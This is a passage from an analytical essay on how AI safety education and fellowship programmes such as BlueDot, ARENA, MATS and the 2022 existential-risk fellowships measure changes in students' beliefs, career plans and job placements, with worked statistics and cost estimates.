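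A knowledge test is more direct. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) offers a possible model, a survey in which AI experts rated nine statements before and after a reading and reported how familiar they were with safety concepts. A course could test knowledge and risk beliefs at the start and end, then check whether the students who learned the most also changed their minds. If the students with the lowest scores became the most alarmed, the course probably frightened them more than it taught them. The weakness of this method is that organisers usually write the test, so a student could do well by defining the terms on the syllabus without having encountered any good objections to the material.

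For this reason, it's also worth asking students to make the best case against their own view, and having someone who holds the opposing view mark the answers. The argument in Anders's study would make a good exercise. One of its steps is that an AGI with almost any goal would cause a catastrophe if it pursued that goal in a way that overwhelmingly affected the world. A commenter objected that almost any computer program picked at random would crash, yet the programs people use mostly work, because engineers choose and test them. Others replied that engineers make programs work by watching them fail and fixing them, and that people might not get a second chance with a sufficiently powerful AI. The first commenter expected early AIs to be too weak for this to matter.

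A student whose estimate rose from 10% to 40% has probably done some thinking if she can explain this objection fairly, but if she can only repeat the original argument, she may just have had a confident teacher. The same test would be useful for sceptics. For example, dvd's students could be asked to explain why someone might be afraid of a system that does nothing until it gets a prompt.

A student is unlikely to pass such a test if the course never taught her the opposing arguments. Critics complained that Anders set no homework, left no time outside class for finding counterarguments and didn't invite an expert who disagreed with him. Some of the Harvard students also wanted more time to question guest speakers and more encouragement to challenge contested claims in the field, according to *Reflections on TA-ing Harvard's first AI safety course*.

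Organisers can also ask about each step of the argument separately. Scott Alexander (2016), in *AI Persuasion Experiment Results*, did this with about 3,000 readers of his blog. The last digit of their birth date determined which of five essays they read. Four were about AI risk, and the fifth, about whether we live in a simulation, was a control. Readers then answered on a scale from 1 to 10. Their overall concern about AI risk rose by about half a point, and their average answers on the separate steps changed as follows:

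| How likely is it that… | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| people will invent human-level AI before 2100 | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| it will become superintelligent within 30 years | 7.3 | 7.3 |
| it will become superintelligent within one year | 4.8 | 5.2 |
| a superintelligent AI would turn hostile | 6.4 | 6.8 |
| a hostile superintelligence would defeat humans | 6.8 | 7.1 |

The essays focused on different steps, so readers who had absorbed an essay's argument should have changed their answers most on the step it supported. Alexander found little sign of this. He suggested that readers who became more convinced overall had raised their answers at every step, though the data were too noisy to be sure. If he was right, many of these readers had changed their general attitude more than their understanding of the argument.

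Concern was significantly higher among readers of the four AI essays than among those who read the control, so answering questions about AI doesn't account for the rise. But most people could tell whether their essay was trying to convince them. A commenter suspected that some had agreed out of politeness, and wondered whether a less popular blogger would get the same result. Alexander had tried to reduce this problem by giving only half the sample a first survey, so that the other half had no earlier answer to raise. Both halves gave similar results, but the commenter pointed out that people can be polite without remembering an earlier answer.

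### Half a year later

Some of the change people report on the day may soon wear off, including the rise Kestin and Soares found after the talk at Harvard. When Alexander surveyed his readers again after a month, about two-thirds of the effect remained. According to a commenter who looked at the numbers, 3,627 people took the first survey and 2,347 took the second. If readers who disliked the essays were less likely to take the second survey, the effect may have faded more than the surveys show.

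In February and March 2022, Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each, gave them arguments for why advanced AI might be dangerous and discussed what they thought. Five to six months later, Gates emailed 86 of them, and 82 replied. In *Predicting research interest in AI alignment*, Gates reports that 51% of those who replied, or about 42 people, said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs. Even if it had no lasting effect on the other 15 researchers, that is 43% of everyone interviewed.

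This is a high figure for one conversation. But Gates asked only for a yes or no, so it's unclear what sort of effect people had in mind. A researcher whose risk estimate rose from 5% to 6% could say yes, and so could one who found the arguments weak and became less worried. The question was also retrospective, and it came from the person who had conducted the interview.

During the interviews, Gates also asked some researchers whether they had changed their minds about anything, and 24 of 58 said yes. The true share is probably lower, because Gates tended not to ask people who seemed frustrated. Those who said yes were much more likely to report a lasting effect months later, with a correlation of 0.49 among the 50 people who answered both questions. Gates concluded that it's worth asking people on the spot. It probably is, though some people may be more willing than others to say that a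 conversation changed them, and they would tend to say yes both times.

It's hard to know how far this applies to courses. Almost all the researchers had submitted papers to leading machine learning conferences. Only two were undergraduates, and 38 were PhD students. Each talked privately with someone who could respond to their particular objections, and a student in a group of eight gets much less of that. But a course lasts for weeks, and students may make friends there who keep them thinking about the subject.

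An organiser could learn more than Gates did by asking students the original probability question again after six months, without reminding them of their first answers. A comparison group would help account for the effect of news. It would also help to ask students which recent events they had heard about, since dvd's summer class hadn't heard about the Hugging Face attack.

A smaller share of the researchers, 15%, told Gates that the interview had led them to take a new action at work. Strangely, none of them had said during the interview that they would be interested in working on AI alignment.

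## Career intentions before and after a course

None of the researchers who later took action at work had expressed interest during Gates's interviews. Organisers usually still have to rely on counts of interested students, because a student's first job in the field may be years away.

### How organisers ask about plans

Some organisers ask for the probability that a participant will work in the field. Others ask what participants will do next, or ask at the end whether the course has changed their career plans.

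Asking students to estimate a probability can capture small changes in their intentions, and organisers can later compare the estimates with what students did. But organisers need to define the outcome in advance. If a student gives a 70% chance that she will "work in AI safety" and then joins a bank's chatbot-testing team, she and the organiser may disagree about whether it happened. Answers are easier to check if the question names an activity, a minimum amount of it and a date. For example, an organiser could ask how likely the student is to spend at least three of the next 18 months in a paid job, doctoral programme or funded project whose stated purpose is to make advanced AI safe. Someone could check most of the answers on LinkedIn in a few minutes each.

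*Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights* reports what 61 participants in AGI Safety Fundamentals, an early version of BlueDot's alignment course, planned to do afterwards. The vast majority said they would look for a job, internship or fellowship. Many planned to read more, or to apply for, start or finish a degree. Only two planned to seek funding, which surprised the analyst. These answers don't show whether the course changed anyone's plans, because the analysis has no earlier answers to compare them with and many students would be looking for a job or internship anyway.

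Asking people how a course changed their plans has the same weakness as asking them retrospectively about their beliefs, and the answers can be hard to interpret. ARENA, a five-week course in London that teaches machine learning skills for AI safety research, asked its summer 2026 participants whether their career goals had shifted. Eighteen of the 26 said they had shifted at least partly, and four of those 18 called the change significant. But a shift could mean moving from academia to AI safety, from one kind of safety research to another, or out of the field.

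An organiser who asks students about their career plans in several ways can choose which results to publish. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, a 2026 audit of 17 programmes, found none that had specified its outcome measures before a cohort started.

### The joint survey of 2022

In summer 2022, three programmes paid a total of 78 fellows to research existential risks, which are threats to humanity's survival or long-term future. The programmes were the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI), its Swiss counterpart CHERI, and CERI in Cambridge, which ERA later took over. Fellows had mentors and worked for eight or ten weeks. The programmes agreed on a common set of questions for the start, middle and end of the summer. The person who analysed the answers had helped design CERI's application process but didn't run the fellowship from day to day.

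Fellows gave the probability, from 0 to 1, that they would spend at least five years in a job "closely related to x-risk mitigation". The survey specified five years so that people would think about how they would spend their working time rather than about the vaguer idea of a career. The answers are slow to check, since a fellow who went straight into such a job in September 2022 won't reach five years until September 2027. People could also disagree about which jobs are "closely related".

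The average answer was about 0.8 at the start, and it didn't measurably rise by the end.

CHERI's fellows were less committed than the others, by about one standard deviation (a measure of how widely answers spread around their average). Their answers also changed more. Four gave much lower probabilities at the end than at the start, but a CHERI fellow also reported the largest increase in the survey.

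Most of the 78 are missing from these comparisons. Fellows signed their answers with a code they made up, and the analyst could link only 25 of the 50 people who completed the final survey to a first survey. In two cases, two sets of answers had the same code, so the analyst discarded all four. Only the final survey asked which programme a fellow belonged to, so the analyst couldn't assign anyone who skipped it to a programme. Fellows skipped surveys even though all three programmes had set aside time for the surveys and some had sent several reminders.

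With 25 people, the survey could easily have missed a small rise. Suppose that the changes in fellows' answers had a standard deviation of 0.15. The standard error of the average change, which measures how far chance is likely to push it, would be:

0.15 ÷ √25 = 0.03

The 95% margin of error is about twice that, or 0.06 in either direction. A true rise from 0.80 to 0.85 would be hard to distinguish from no change, while a rise to 0.95 would be obvious. The survey is therefore decent evidence against a large average effect on the fellows who answered, but weak evidence against a small one.

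### Why the average stayed flat

The analyst suggested a ceiling effect, since someone who starts at 0.8 can rise by at most 0.2 but can fall by 0.8. A student's commitment may also grow without changing her answer. She might be fairly sure of her plans in June but tempted by a job in finance, and be ready to turn that job down by September, yet answer 0.9 both times.

The ceiling can't be the whole explanation, because CHERI's fellows had the most room to rise and didn't all do so. One fellow's score rose a long way, but four others fell sharply.

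Admissions probably matter more. CERI took 24 of about 650 applicants and SERI took 33 of about 325, while CHERI took 21 of only about 80. With so many applicants, CERI and SERI could fill their places, intentionally or not, with people who had already chosen this career. Naomi Nederlof of CHERI said her programme had deliberately accepted some people who knew less about existential risks, most of whom had heard of the programme through Swiss university newsletters. CHERI hoped to make more difference to them than to already committed people who might have got into a similar programme elsewhere.

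If the result is due to selection, meaning that people who enrol are already inclined towards AI safety careers, the survey provides little evidence about how a fellowship affects someone who is undecided.

A University of Chicago fellowship on existential risks, run that same summer, reported different results. It advertised only to the university's own students, and about two-thirds of its fellows were new to the subject. Its organiser saw a "dramatic increase" in how important the newcomers thought the work was. Many also wrote that they intended to work on existential risks, which they hadn't done when asked the same question earlier. This would be expected if the other programmes had mostly admitted people who had already made up their minds. However, the organiser gave no figures for these changes and used a different survey. The survey also recorded only intentions, which are easier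 to state at 20 than to act on later by giving up another career.

It's also possible that the three fellowships had no effect on career plans, even among fellows whose plans could still have changed. The fellowships could still have been useful, since fellows listed networking, learning to do research and becoming stronger candidates for academic jobs among the most valuable parts of the summer, and all of these can benefit someone who has already chosen a career.

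Organisers could do a few things to tell these explanations apart:

- To test for a ceiling, they could ask something that committed people don't all answer in the same way, such as how large a pay cut they would accept to work in the field.
- To separate selection from a lack of effect, they could admit some undecided people on purpose, as CHERI did, and report their results separately.
- They could also plot each person's change against their first answer. But people who gave an unusually low answer on the first day would tend to give a higher one later even without a fellowship, so a rise among them isn't enough by itself.

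The flat result may not apply to students on introductory courses. The fellows had full-time research jobs, a much larger commitment than most introductory students have made. The fellowships also covered several risks, including pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. AI was the fellows' most common choice of greatest risk at both the start and the end of the summer, while climate change became a less common choice. A fellow who switched from climate change to AI safety could have given the same probability both times, so the answers would not have shown the kind of change that AI safety courses are meant to produce.

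### Four rounds of ARENA

ARENA asks its participants at the start and end how confident they are, out of 10, that AI safety is the right field for them. Its last four rounds had these averages:

| Round | Participants | Start | End | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARENA, April–May 2025 | 28 | 7.9 | 8.4 | +0.5 |
| ARENA, September–October 2025 | 27 | 7.7 | 8.4 | +0.7 |
| ARENA, January–February 2026 | 29 | 8.3 | 8.7 | +0.4 |
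| ARENA, May–June 2026 | 26 | 7.4 | 8.7 | +1.3 |

Confidence rose in every round, whereas the 2022 fellowships did not show a consistent rise. Attrition can explain little of the increase, at least in the latest round, where one person left early and the remaining 26 all answered both surveys.

ARENA's last two groups finished at the same level of confidence, but the latest rose more because it started lower. ARENA presents this larger rise as a sign that the programme helps people test their fit for the field. The lower a group started, the more it rose. A ceiling effect would produce this pattern, and so would a course that leaves most people about equally confident, wherever they began. The latest group also included many academics from outside AI safety. If the next group consists of people who already work in the field, the rise will probably be smaller, even if the teaching is just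 as good.

Participants' listed next steps are even closer to the ceiling. In each of the four rounds, all but one participant had a position lined up, was in a hiring process, or was applying or planning to apply for work in the field. Even the exceptions stayed close to the field. One from early 2026 already worked on alignment part-time and didn't want to go full-time, and one from the summer planned to work where AI safety meets biosecurity. Because nearly everyone scores the maximum, this measure can't be used to tell a good round from a mediocre one.

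Many of these participants had made their plans before they arrived. According to ARENA, all six summer participants with confirmed jobs already had their offers when the course began, as did most of the eight with offers in spring 2025. ARENA also says one of its main admission criteria is how likely applicants are to pursue AI safety, as opposed to AI development in general.

Such selection can also distort the first answer. In an interview with Gaspar, Carolina Oliveira, who then worked for the bootcamp organiser ML4Good, said that applicants' plans and intentions mattered even more than their technical background. The organisation had added a short interview partly because applicants can use language models to fake motivation in a written application. In its call for this year's bootcamps, ML4Good (2026) looks for people who have already taken a first step into AI safety, such as a BlueDot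 course.

Applicants who know that their stated career plans can affect admission have a reason to sound more certain than they are. If an organiser used the application form as the first survey, an applicant who wrote "definitely" to get a place and honestly answered "probably" at the end would look like someone the course had put off. Organisers would do better to ask again after admission and tell people that their answers can't affect their place.

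### A quarter of eight people

Intention figures from volunteer-run courses tend to be much weaker evidence. AIS Collab Germany, which runs an introductory course in discussion groups, reports that about a quarter of its participants plan a long-term career in AI safety. But only about 18 of the 63 people who attended at least one session in winter 2023 answered the final survey, as did about eight of 60 in summer 2024. A quarter of those respondents is six or seven people, out of 123 participants.

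It is also unclear what those people intended. The summary describes a long-term career, but the winter results include internships and theses, and the summer results mention plans to "explore" careers related to AI safety. A student could write a thesis on AI safety without intending to stay in the field. AIS Collab Germany calls its results indicative, not definitive, and recommends another survey three months after the course.

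### When a student loses interest

A fall in students' intention to work in AI safety can be a good result. Suppose a student thinks there is a 60% chance that she will become an AI safety researcher. She spends five weeks debugging experiments, finds that she hates it and lowers her estimate to 10%. The course may have saved her from a miserable doctorate. A classmate with no talent for research may become more determined to do it. An organiser who counts only increases in intention as successes would include the classmate and leave out the first student.

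ARENA says it would consider a loss of confidence equally useful. In its 2024 round, two of 33 participants turned against working in AI safety. A commenter on ARENA's report doubted that five weeks with all expenses paid was a cheap way to find this out, and suggested a hackathon instead. ARENA replied that it covers only travel and accommodation, pays no stipends, and that two out of 33 was quite low. Another commenter pointed to a grant of £245,895 for that round, or about £7,450 per participant. That is a lot to spend if the only benefit is a change of mind, but little compared with the cost of several years in the wrong career. A weekend hackathon would cost far less but might be too short for someone to discover that they dislike the work.

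Some falls in ratings are bad news, however. The 2022 fellows also rated how comfortable they would be with a research project of a year or more. The average barely changed, but a few people's ratings fell a lot. The analyst thought that some might have been unpleasantly surprised by what research is like, and warned that fellows who struggle can become demotivated or burn out. A fellow who has learned that she dislikes research may need advice about other careers, while one whose mentor was absent needs a better one. Their ratings would look the same, so organisers need to ask people why their answers fell.

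### From plans to work

BlueDot evaluated its June 2024 alignment course using attendance, ratings of the readings, how well participants seemed to understand the material, and the number and quality of their final projects. In *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective*, Jones (2024) explained that BlueDot wanted to know whether more people were having a positive impact, but that this was very difficult to measure. Jones added that even with perfect information about what graduates did and how much BlueDot had contributed, the results would come slowly, because many people need further training first.

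Half the participants submitted a project, up from 36% in the March course. Judges rated 56% of the projects as high-quality, up from 42%, so 28% of all participants submitted a high-quality project, up from 15%. The project phase allowed about 20 hours of work, so finishing a project is better evidence of commitment than a survey answer. But BlueDot added templates, weekly goals and more check-ins between the two courses, and Jones thought changes like these might explain why more people kept attending during the project phase. They could also have helped more people finish without making anyone more interested in an AI safety career.

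Jones judged participants' motivation separately, using interviews, conversations with facilitators, participants' projects and some of their early steps after the course. He wrote that BlueDot was doing an "okay, but not excellent" job, because participants often failed to grasp the impact of catastrophic risks or misunderstood which parts of AI safety BlueDot thought they should work on. Another member of staff could have come to a different view from the same interviews.

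People who intend to work in the field can also get stuck for reasons that have little to do with motivation. *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights* includes an early 2021 survey by the charity AI Safety Support, which asked people interested in the field what would help them. A former employee of the charity recalled in a comment that many respondents had asked for help that already existed but that they hadn't heard of. She couldn't remember the exact share, but put it between 20% and 70%. A list of programmes and deadlines might help these people more than another week of studying arguments about risk.

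There is little direct evidence on how well stated intentions predict later work in AI safety. BlueDot followed up with alumni of its 2022 course and estimated that 105 more of them were working on AI safety than when it accepted them, and that 20 of the 105 had expressed no interest beforehand. So a student who doesn't plan a career in the field may still end up in it. An organiser would also want to know how many students who planned such a career never started one.

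A course could test students' career predictions by keeping each student's answers and checking what they are doing a year or two later. Student groups can do this easily because they often hear where their members go next. The Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative, for example, lists MATS and ERA among the places its members went in 2025–26. If ten students each gave an 80% chance of working in the field within 18 months and only five did, the organiser should treat the next group's 80% with some caution.

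The same records could show whether a rise during the course was real. Suppose one group of students started at 40%, another started at 80%, and both finished at 80%. If their final answers are equally reliable, about the same share of each group should later be working in the field. If the share is much lower among those who started at 40%, much of their rise was probably enthusiasm they felt on the last day.

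## Counting who went to work on AI safety

Counts of alumni working in AI safety could be the strongest figures these programmes publish, because it's easier to check whether people have jobs than whether they seriously intend to get them. But two honest organisers can get very different results from the same alumni, depending on how they find people, what they count as AI safety work, when they check and which total they divide by.

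### Asking alumni and looking them up

Organisers can send alumni a survey or look them up on LinkedIn and personal websites.

A survey can collect details that a profile rarely shows, such as how many days a week a researcher spends on safety and whether she already had her job offer when the course began. But it depends on alumni replying, and those with good news are probably more likely to reply.

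An organiser can try to look up everyone on the list without needing their help. Job titles can be vague, though. A "research engineer" at an AI company may be trying to stop its models from deceiving people or to make them cheaper to run. Profiles also go out of date. On its alumni page, ERA lists one former fellow under the Centre for the Governance of AI, but says further up the page that she now works at Microsoft.

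Counting placements directly and estimating them with a model can give very different totals. Upwardly Global, an American charity that helps immigrants find professional jobs, had confirmed 12,242 placements by contacting alumni. It used a model to estimate that 35,000 had found work over 25 years. The direct count misses alumni the charity lost touch with. The modelled total may be closer to the number who found work, but many people would find work over 25 years without any help.

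It's best to use both surveys and sources such as LinkedIn, and to publish how many people each method found. Providence College's *Graduate First Destination Outcomes* is a good example from outside AI safety. The college verified what 192 of its 294 recent graduate students were doing, 66 through a survey and 126 through LinkedIn and other sources. It reports that 98% were working or studying. Because the college published both totals, readers can calculate that if the 98% refers to the 192, about 188 people, or 64% of all 294, were confirmed to be working or studying.

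### What counts as AI safety work

The simplest rule is to count people by employer. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) does this for the whole field. It lists organisations that focus on AGI safety or contribute significantly to it, including through governance and advocacy, and estimates how many full-time equivalents work at each. The total was about 1,100 in 2025, up from about 400 in 2022. One reader thought the list missed dozens of organisations that do at least some work on AI safety, so even this rule requires a lot of judgement about which organisations to include.

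It is hard to tell from an employer's name whether someone at a large AI company or in government works on AI safety. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) lists the US Senate among the places its alumni went in 2025, but a Senate aide might work mostly on AI legislation or mostly on farm subsidies. ERA's list of 27 alumni working on AI risk includes three people at a grantmaker, a magazine and Entrepreneur First, which helps people start companies. All three may well be doing valuable work on AI safety, but another organiser could reasonably leave them out and report 24.

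An organiser can avoid some of this by judging each job by what the person spends most of her time doing. That requires a survey or a fairly informative profile.

It's also unclear whether more training counts as work. *Where do AI safety fellows go?* covers 647 current and former participants in nine advanced fellowships, including ERA and MATS. About 11% of them, and 20% of those from ERA, went on to another fellowship. Someone who goes from one paid research fellowship to the next is doing AI safety research but doesn't yet have a job in the field. Organisers could report such people, along with doctoral students, separately from those with jobs.

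The count also depends on when it is taken. A count of people who found work "within six months" can include someone who took a three-month contract and has since left the field, while a count of people working in the field today would not. Someone who starts a doctorate to prepare for a safety career might not appear in either count for years.

Finally, organisers have to choose which group to use as the denominator for the placement rate. Suppose a course offers 100 places, 80 people start, 50 finish, and 15 of the finishers get jobs in AI safety. The placement rate is 15% of offers, 19% of starters or 30% of finishers. If the organiser can reach only 30 finishers, including all 15 with jobs, she could report a rate of 50% among those she reached.

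### From 18 people to 123

BlueDot Impact's study of its 2022 alignment course is more useful than a list of successful alumni because it covers everyone BlueDot offered a place and includes a count of people working on AI safety before the course.

BlueDot received 450 applications and accepted 342, or about three-quarters. Applicants sent a CV or LinkedIn profile and described their experience in AI safety and their career plans. From this, BlueDot estimated that 18 of the 342 were already working on AI safety when it accepted them.

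In January 2024, about two years later, BlueDot surveyed alumni and searched online for signs that each was doing "AI safety-motivated work". It concluded that 123 were working on AI safety roughly full-time. Whether work counts as "AI safety-motivated" depends partly on a person's reasons for doing it, which are hard to judge from a LinkedIn page.

BlueDot says the 123 people were 37% of the 342, but they were 36%. This trivial difference could be a mistake, or BlueDot may have left a few people out of the total when it calculated the percentage.

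A bigger problem is that the 342 includes everyone who was offered a place, whether or not they took the course. BlueDot didn't systematically track attendance in 2022 and says it had "no idea" who was at each session. It still calls the 123 "graduates" in its conclusion, although that number would include anyone who accepted a place, skipped every session and later joined a safety organisation.

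Dividing by offers is reasonable because an organiser can't raise the result by losing her least interested students, but it measures something slightly different from the share of attendees who entered the field. If 80 of the 342 people offered places never turned up and none of those 80 entered the field, the share among attendees would be 47%.

The count of 105 newcomers is also uncertain. BlueDot subtracted the 18 people who started in the field from the 123 who were working in it two years later, which is correct only if all 18 were still there. If three had left, there would be 108 newcomers. Assuming that none did, 105 of the 324 people who weren't already in the field entered it, or 32%. That is a better figure to quote than 36%, because the course can't have brought in people who were already there.

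*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* provides a rough check, putting the field at 1,100 full-time equivalents. The 123 alumni equal 11% of that figure, even though BlueDot counted them about a year earlier. Perhaps one course did reach that much of the field, but BlueDot may also have counted independent researchers or doctoral students, whom a list of organisations would tend to miss.

### The 20 and the 85

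BlueDot divides the 105 newcomers by what they wrote in their applications. Twenty had expressed no interest in an AI safety career and either intended to do something else or hadn't done any career planning. The other 85 wanted to work in AI safety and had tentative plans, but weren't yet contributing.

BlueDot compared the 20 participants' plans from January 2022 with what they did afterwards and with their survey answers. In the main text, it concludes that "most of the 20" would not be working in AI safety if they hadn't taken the course, but in the conclusion it credits the course with all 20. "Most" could mean as few as 11, and BlueDot gives no reason for raising the number, so the more cautious wording is safer to use.

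A big advantage of using the plans on application forms as a baseline is that people wrote them down before the course, so the record doesn't depend on memory. But the plans may not be good predictions of what people would have done without the course.

People who write that they have no career plan haven't ruled anything out. A student who hasn't thought about careers but applies for a course on AI alignment is already much more likely than most students to end up in the field. During those two years, OpenAI also released ChatGPT, in November 2022, and AI safety organisations were hiring. Some of the 20 might have changed their minds because of the news or because there were jobs to apply for. It would help to know how many of the 20 had no plan and how many had a different career in mind, because the course is more likely to have influenced the career choices of the second group.

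The form could also lead BlueDot to underestimate its effect, since applicants may exaggerate their interest to get a place. If ten undecided people wrote that they planned a career in the field, BlueDot would have put them among the 85 and credited the course only with speeding them up. Some of the 85 who meant what they wrote might also have dropped their plans without the course, since people often don't follow through on tentative plans.

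BlueDot doesn't report how many of the 342 had initially expressed no interest. If there were 40, half entered the field, which would be extraordinary, but if there were 200, only a tenth did. A tenth might still be impressive, though some of those people would probably have entered such a small, growing field anyway.

One of the two people who ran the course wrote the study, which adds a risk of bias. Anyone who knows that a person now works at a safety organisation may read their old application differently. An organiser could avoid this by having someone sort the applications before anybody looks up the jobs. BlueDot could also have followed up the 108 applicants it didn't offer places to and compared them with the 342.

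### What each newcomer cost

BlueDot puts the cost at roughly £440 per student. If that means each of the 342 people with an offer, the course cost about £150,000:

£440 × 342 = £150,480

The cost per person depends on who counts as a success:

| Who counts | People | Cost per person |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone with an offer | 342 | £440 |
| All newcomers to the field | 105 | £1,430 |
| Newcomers with no stated interest | 20 | £7,500 |
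| The smallest number that is "most of the 20" | 11 | £13,700 |

Even £13,700 would be cheap for getting someone to spend several years on AI safety who otherwise wouldn't have. It is probably less than a few months of that person's salary at most AI companies. But the true cost was higher, because people usually need more than one course to get a job in the field. ARENA's 2024 round received a grant of about £7,450 per participant. If one of the 20 had gone on to a similar programme, the two together would have cost about £15,000.

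BlueDot also doesn't say whether the £440 includes staff pay. It reports that two staff members spent two weeks on applications and that one worked full-time for three months on logistics. The figure almost certainly leaves out the value of the students' own time.

On the other hand, dividing the full £150,480 by 20 assumes that the course did nothing for anyone else. BlueDot believes that it helped the 85 find impactful roles sooner and do better work in them, which it calls accelerating their impact. This could be worth more than the 20. If the course brought each of the 85 into the field six months earlier, it added 42.5 years of work, at about £3,500 a year:

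£150,480 ÷ (85 × 0.5) ≈ £3,500

If BlueDot brought the 85 people into AI safety work only one month earlier than they would have started otherwise, it added about seven years of work in total, at a cost of about £21,000 per year of work. BlueDot doesn't publish the average number of months or how many of the 85 answered its survey, so readers can't tell which estimate is closer to the truth.

Knowing how many months sooner a course gets someone into AI safety wouldn't be enough to measure the benefit to the field. An engineer who spends another six months at an ordinary software company may arrive with better skills, so the field doesn't lose all of that time. The benefit also depends on who would otherwise have had the job. If a safety organisation has one vacancy and a BlueDot graduate gets it ahead of an equally good applicant, she gains a job, but the organisation does the same amount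 of work as it would have with the other applicant.

This is a real possibility for programmes that help people get hired. An unsigned analysis of an alumni survey by MATS, hosted outside the MATS website, lists what respondents thought the programme had done for them. Increased research or technical skill came up 32 times, a stronger CV 30 times and a reference from a mentor 21 times. A stronger CV or a reference mainly helps someone get a job, whereas better skills make them more useful in it. CVs and references can also help an employer choose the right person.

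To estimate the value of the 85 alumni starting sooner, BlueDot would need to know when each would otherwise have started, what they would have done in the meantime, how long they stayed and how good the next-best candidate was. Alumni can estimate the first two. Employers are better placed to judge the next-best candidate, but they may be reluctant to tell a course organiser that they nearly hired someone else.

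### A quarter in "impactful roles"

BlueDot Impact claims on its home page that 25% of graduates land "impactful roles" within six months. The page has no definition of these roles, no total and no source for the percentage. The website's index lists pages on courses, certificates and attendance, but none on outcomes.

The closest thing to a definition is in BlueDot Impact's *Startup Studio*, which says BlueDot places people in "impactful jobs at AI companies, governments and non-profits". That would cover many jobs, probably including work on pandemic preparedness, since BlueDot also teaches biosecurity. The 25% is therefore unlikely to be the share of graduates who enter AI safety, and quoting it as that share would probably mislead readers.

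BlueDot Impact gave an older figure in a 2025 job advert, which said it had trained about 5,000 people and that around 1,000 graduates worked in "high-impact jobs". If those had all been full-time AI safety jobs, BlueDot graduates would have filled nearly all of the 1,100 full-time equivalents in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, or half the field by BlueDot's own estimate, in *Startup Studio*, that about 2,000 people work on AI safety full-time. "High-impact" therefore probably includes many jobs outside AI safety.

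The 25% can't easily be a share of all 10,000 alumni, either. BlueDot's home page counted just over 6,000 alumni in March 2026, according to a copy stored by the reference site Longterm Wiki. Unless BlueDot has changed how it counts, thousands of people have joined the total since then, and most of them finished too recently for anyone to know where they will be after six months. BlueDot must have calculated the percentage from a smaller group. That group could be everyone who finished in a particular year, which might make the figure quite accurate, or the people who answered a survey, which might make it much too high.

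The word "land" is also ambiguous. Some students already work at AI companies or in government, and it isn't clear whether a promotion or a sideways move would count. BlueDot also offers career transition grants of $20,000 to $200,000 to people who want to leave their jobs and move into the field, and it employs teaching fellows, who lead its discussion groups, at least half-time. Both could be good uses of money, but if BlueDot counts grant recipients and teaching fellows as having landed impactful roles, it can raise its placement rate by paying more of its own graduates.

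The 36% from BlueDot's 2022 course was measured after about two years, compared with six months for the 25%, and it included 18 people who were in the field from the start. The lower figure therefore doesn't show that BlueDot's results have got worse since 2022.

A reader could check a version of the claim like this one, which uses invented numbers: 1,200 people finished a course in the first half of 2025. BlueDot found out what 900 of them were doing. Within six months of finishing, 180 had started a new full-time job whose main purpose was to reduce risks from advanced AI, which is 15% of everyone who finished and 20% of the 900. This is longer than the "25%" on the home page, but BlueDot could put it in a footnote.

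Kairos, a nonprofit that supports university AI safety groups and matches aspiring researchers with mentors, advertises different totals. An unofficial copy of its home page lists over 120 organisers supported, over 40 new groups and over 50 publications. The page also lists full-time job offers as a result of the mentoring programme, but includes no number. Publications and groups are easier to verify than impactful roles, although a group can exist for years without any of its members going to work on AI safety.

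### MATS and ARENA

MATS and ARENA have alumni figures too, but both are advanced programmes that select much more heavily than BlueDot did in 2022:

| Programme | Selection | When counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlueDot, 2022 | 342 offers from 450 applications | About two years later | 36% of people with offers in the field |
| ARENA, early 2026 | 30 places, about 370 applications | Last day | 4 of 29 in hiring processes |
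| MATS | About 120 offers from 2,200 applications (summer 2026) | Up to several years later | About 80% of alumni in the field |

MATS's placement rate of 80% is more than twice BlueDot's 36%, but the programmes started with different kinds of people. In summer 2026, MATS made offers to about one in 18 applicants, after screening them with a language model, scoring their research and technical skills, and having mentors rank those who remained. Many of the people it chose could probably have found work in AI safety without MATS. BlueDot could therefore change more careers even though MATS has the higher placement rate.

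In its call for the summer 2026 programme, MATS gave the 80% as a share of its alumni overall, out of 446 fellows so far. In its call for autumn 2026, it applied the figure only to those who graduated before 2025. The narrower group is a better basis for the figure because everyone in it has had at least a year to find work. Both versions include AI security, so the figure may cover people who protect AI companies from hackers as well as those who study whether the models are safe.

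*Where do AI safety fellows go?* also found a figure of about 80%, for all nine fellowships together. This is weaker independent confirmation than it seems. The analysis covers only people who mention the fellowship on LinkedIn, perhaps a third to a half of all alumni, and it found just 218 profiles for MATS. A commenter suspected that people who have left the field are less likely to mention their fellowship. The sample also includes people who were still on a fellowship, who could easily be counted as working in AI safety. The analyst used AI tools and personal judgement to decide who qualified, and presents the 80% as a rough indication.

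The unsigned analysis of MATS's alumni survey has even higher numbers, but they are hard to interpret. Its table groups 106 respondents by the latest round they attended. Across all rounds, about 95% were at an AI safety organisation and about 81% at a frontier lab (a company that builds the most advanced AI), so at least three-quarters would have to be at both. That is possible only if the analyst counted companies such as OpenAI as AI safety organisations or let people list several employers. Below the table, the analyst puts the share at AI safety organisations at 50% to over 80%, which doesn't match the table. The analyst also warns that the survey mostly reached engaged and successful alumni and treats the results as an upper bound, so neither number is a reliable placement rate for MATS.

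ARENA counts much earlier. It reported that four participants were in hiring processes at the end of its early 2026 round, and that one of them said this was a direct result of the programme. ARENA describes itself as "not a true entry-level AI safety programme", so these results don't show what to expect from an introductory fellowship.

They also don't show how many participants eventually found work. ARENA reported that four of 33 participants (12%) had full-time AI safety roles at the end of the 2024 round, and that another 24 were applying or planning to. That share is a third of BlueDot's, but BlueDot's alumni had two years to find work. A commenter on ARENA's report was impressed that four people had got through full hiring processes in about a month, and asked how ARENA had managed it and what would have happened without the programme. Some participants in later rounds had roles by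 the end because they had received their offers before they arrived.

ARENA published those results almost two years ago. Looking up the 33 participants would take an afternoon and would show how many of the 24 who were looking for work in AI safety found it.

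## Who is missing from the figures

Organisers can look up where a former student works, but they rely on surveys to learn about beliefs and plans. Figures on beliefs and plans therefore cover only people who applied, got in, finished the course and answered the survey. People who already care about AI safety are more likely to get through each of these steps.

### Who applies, stays and answers

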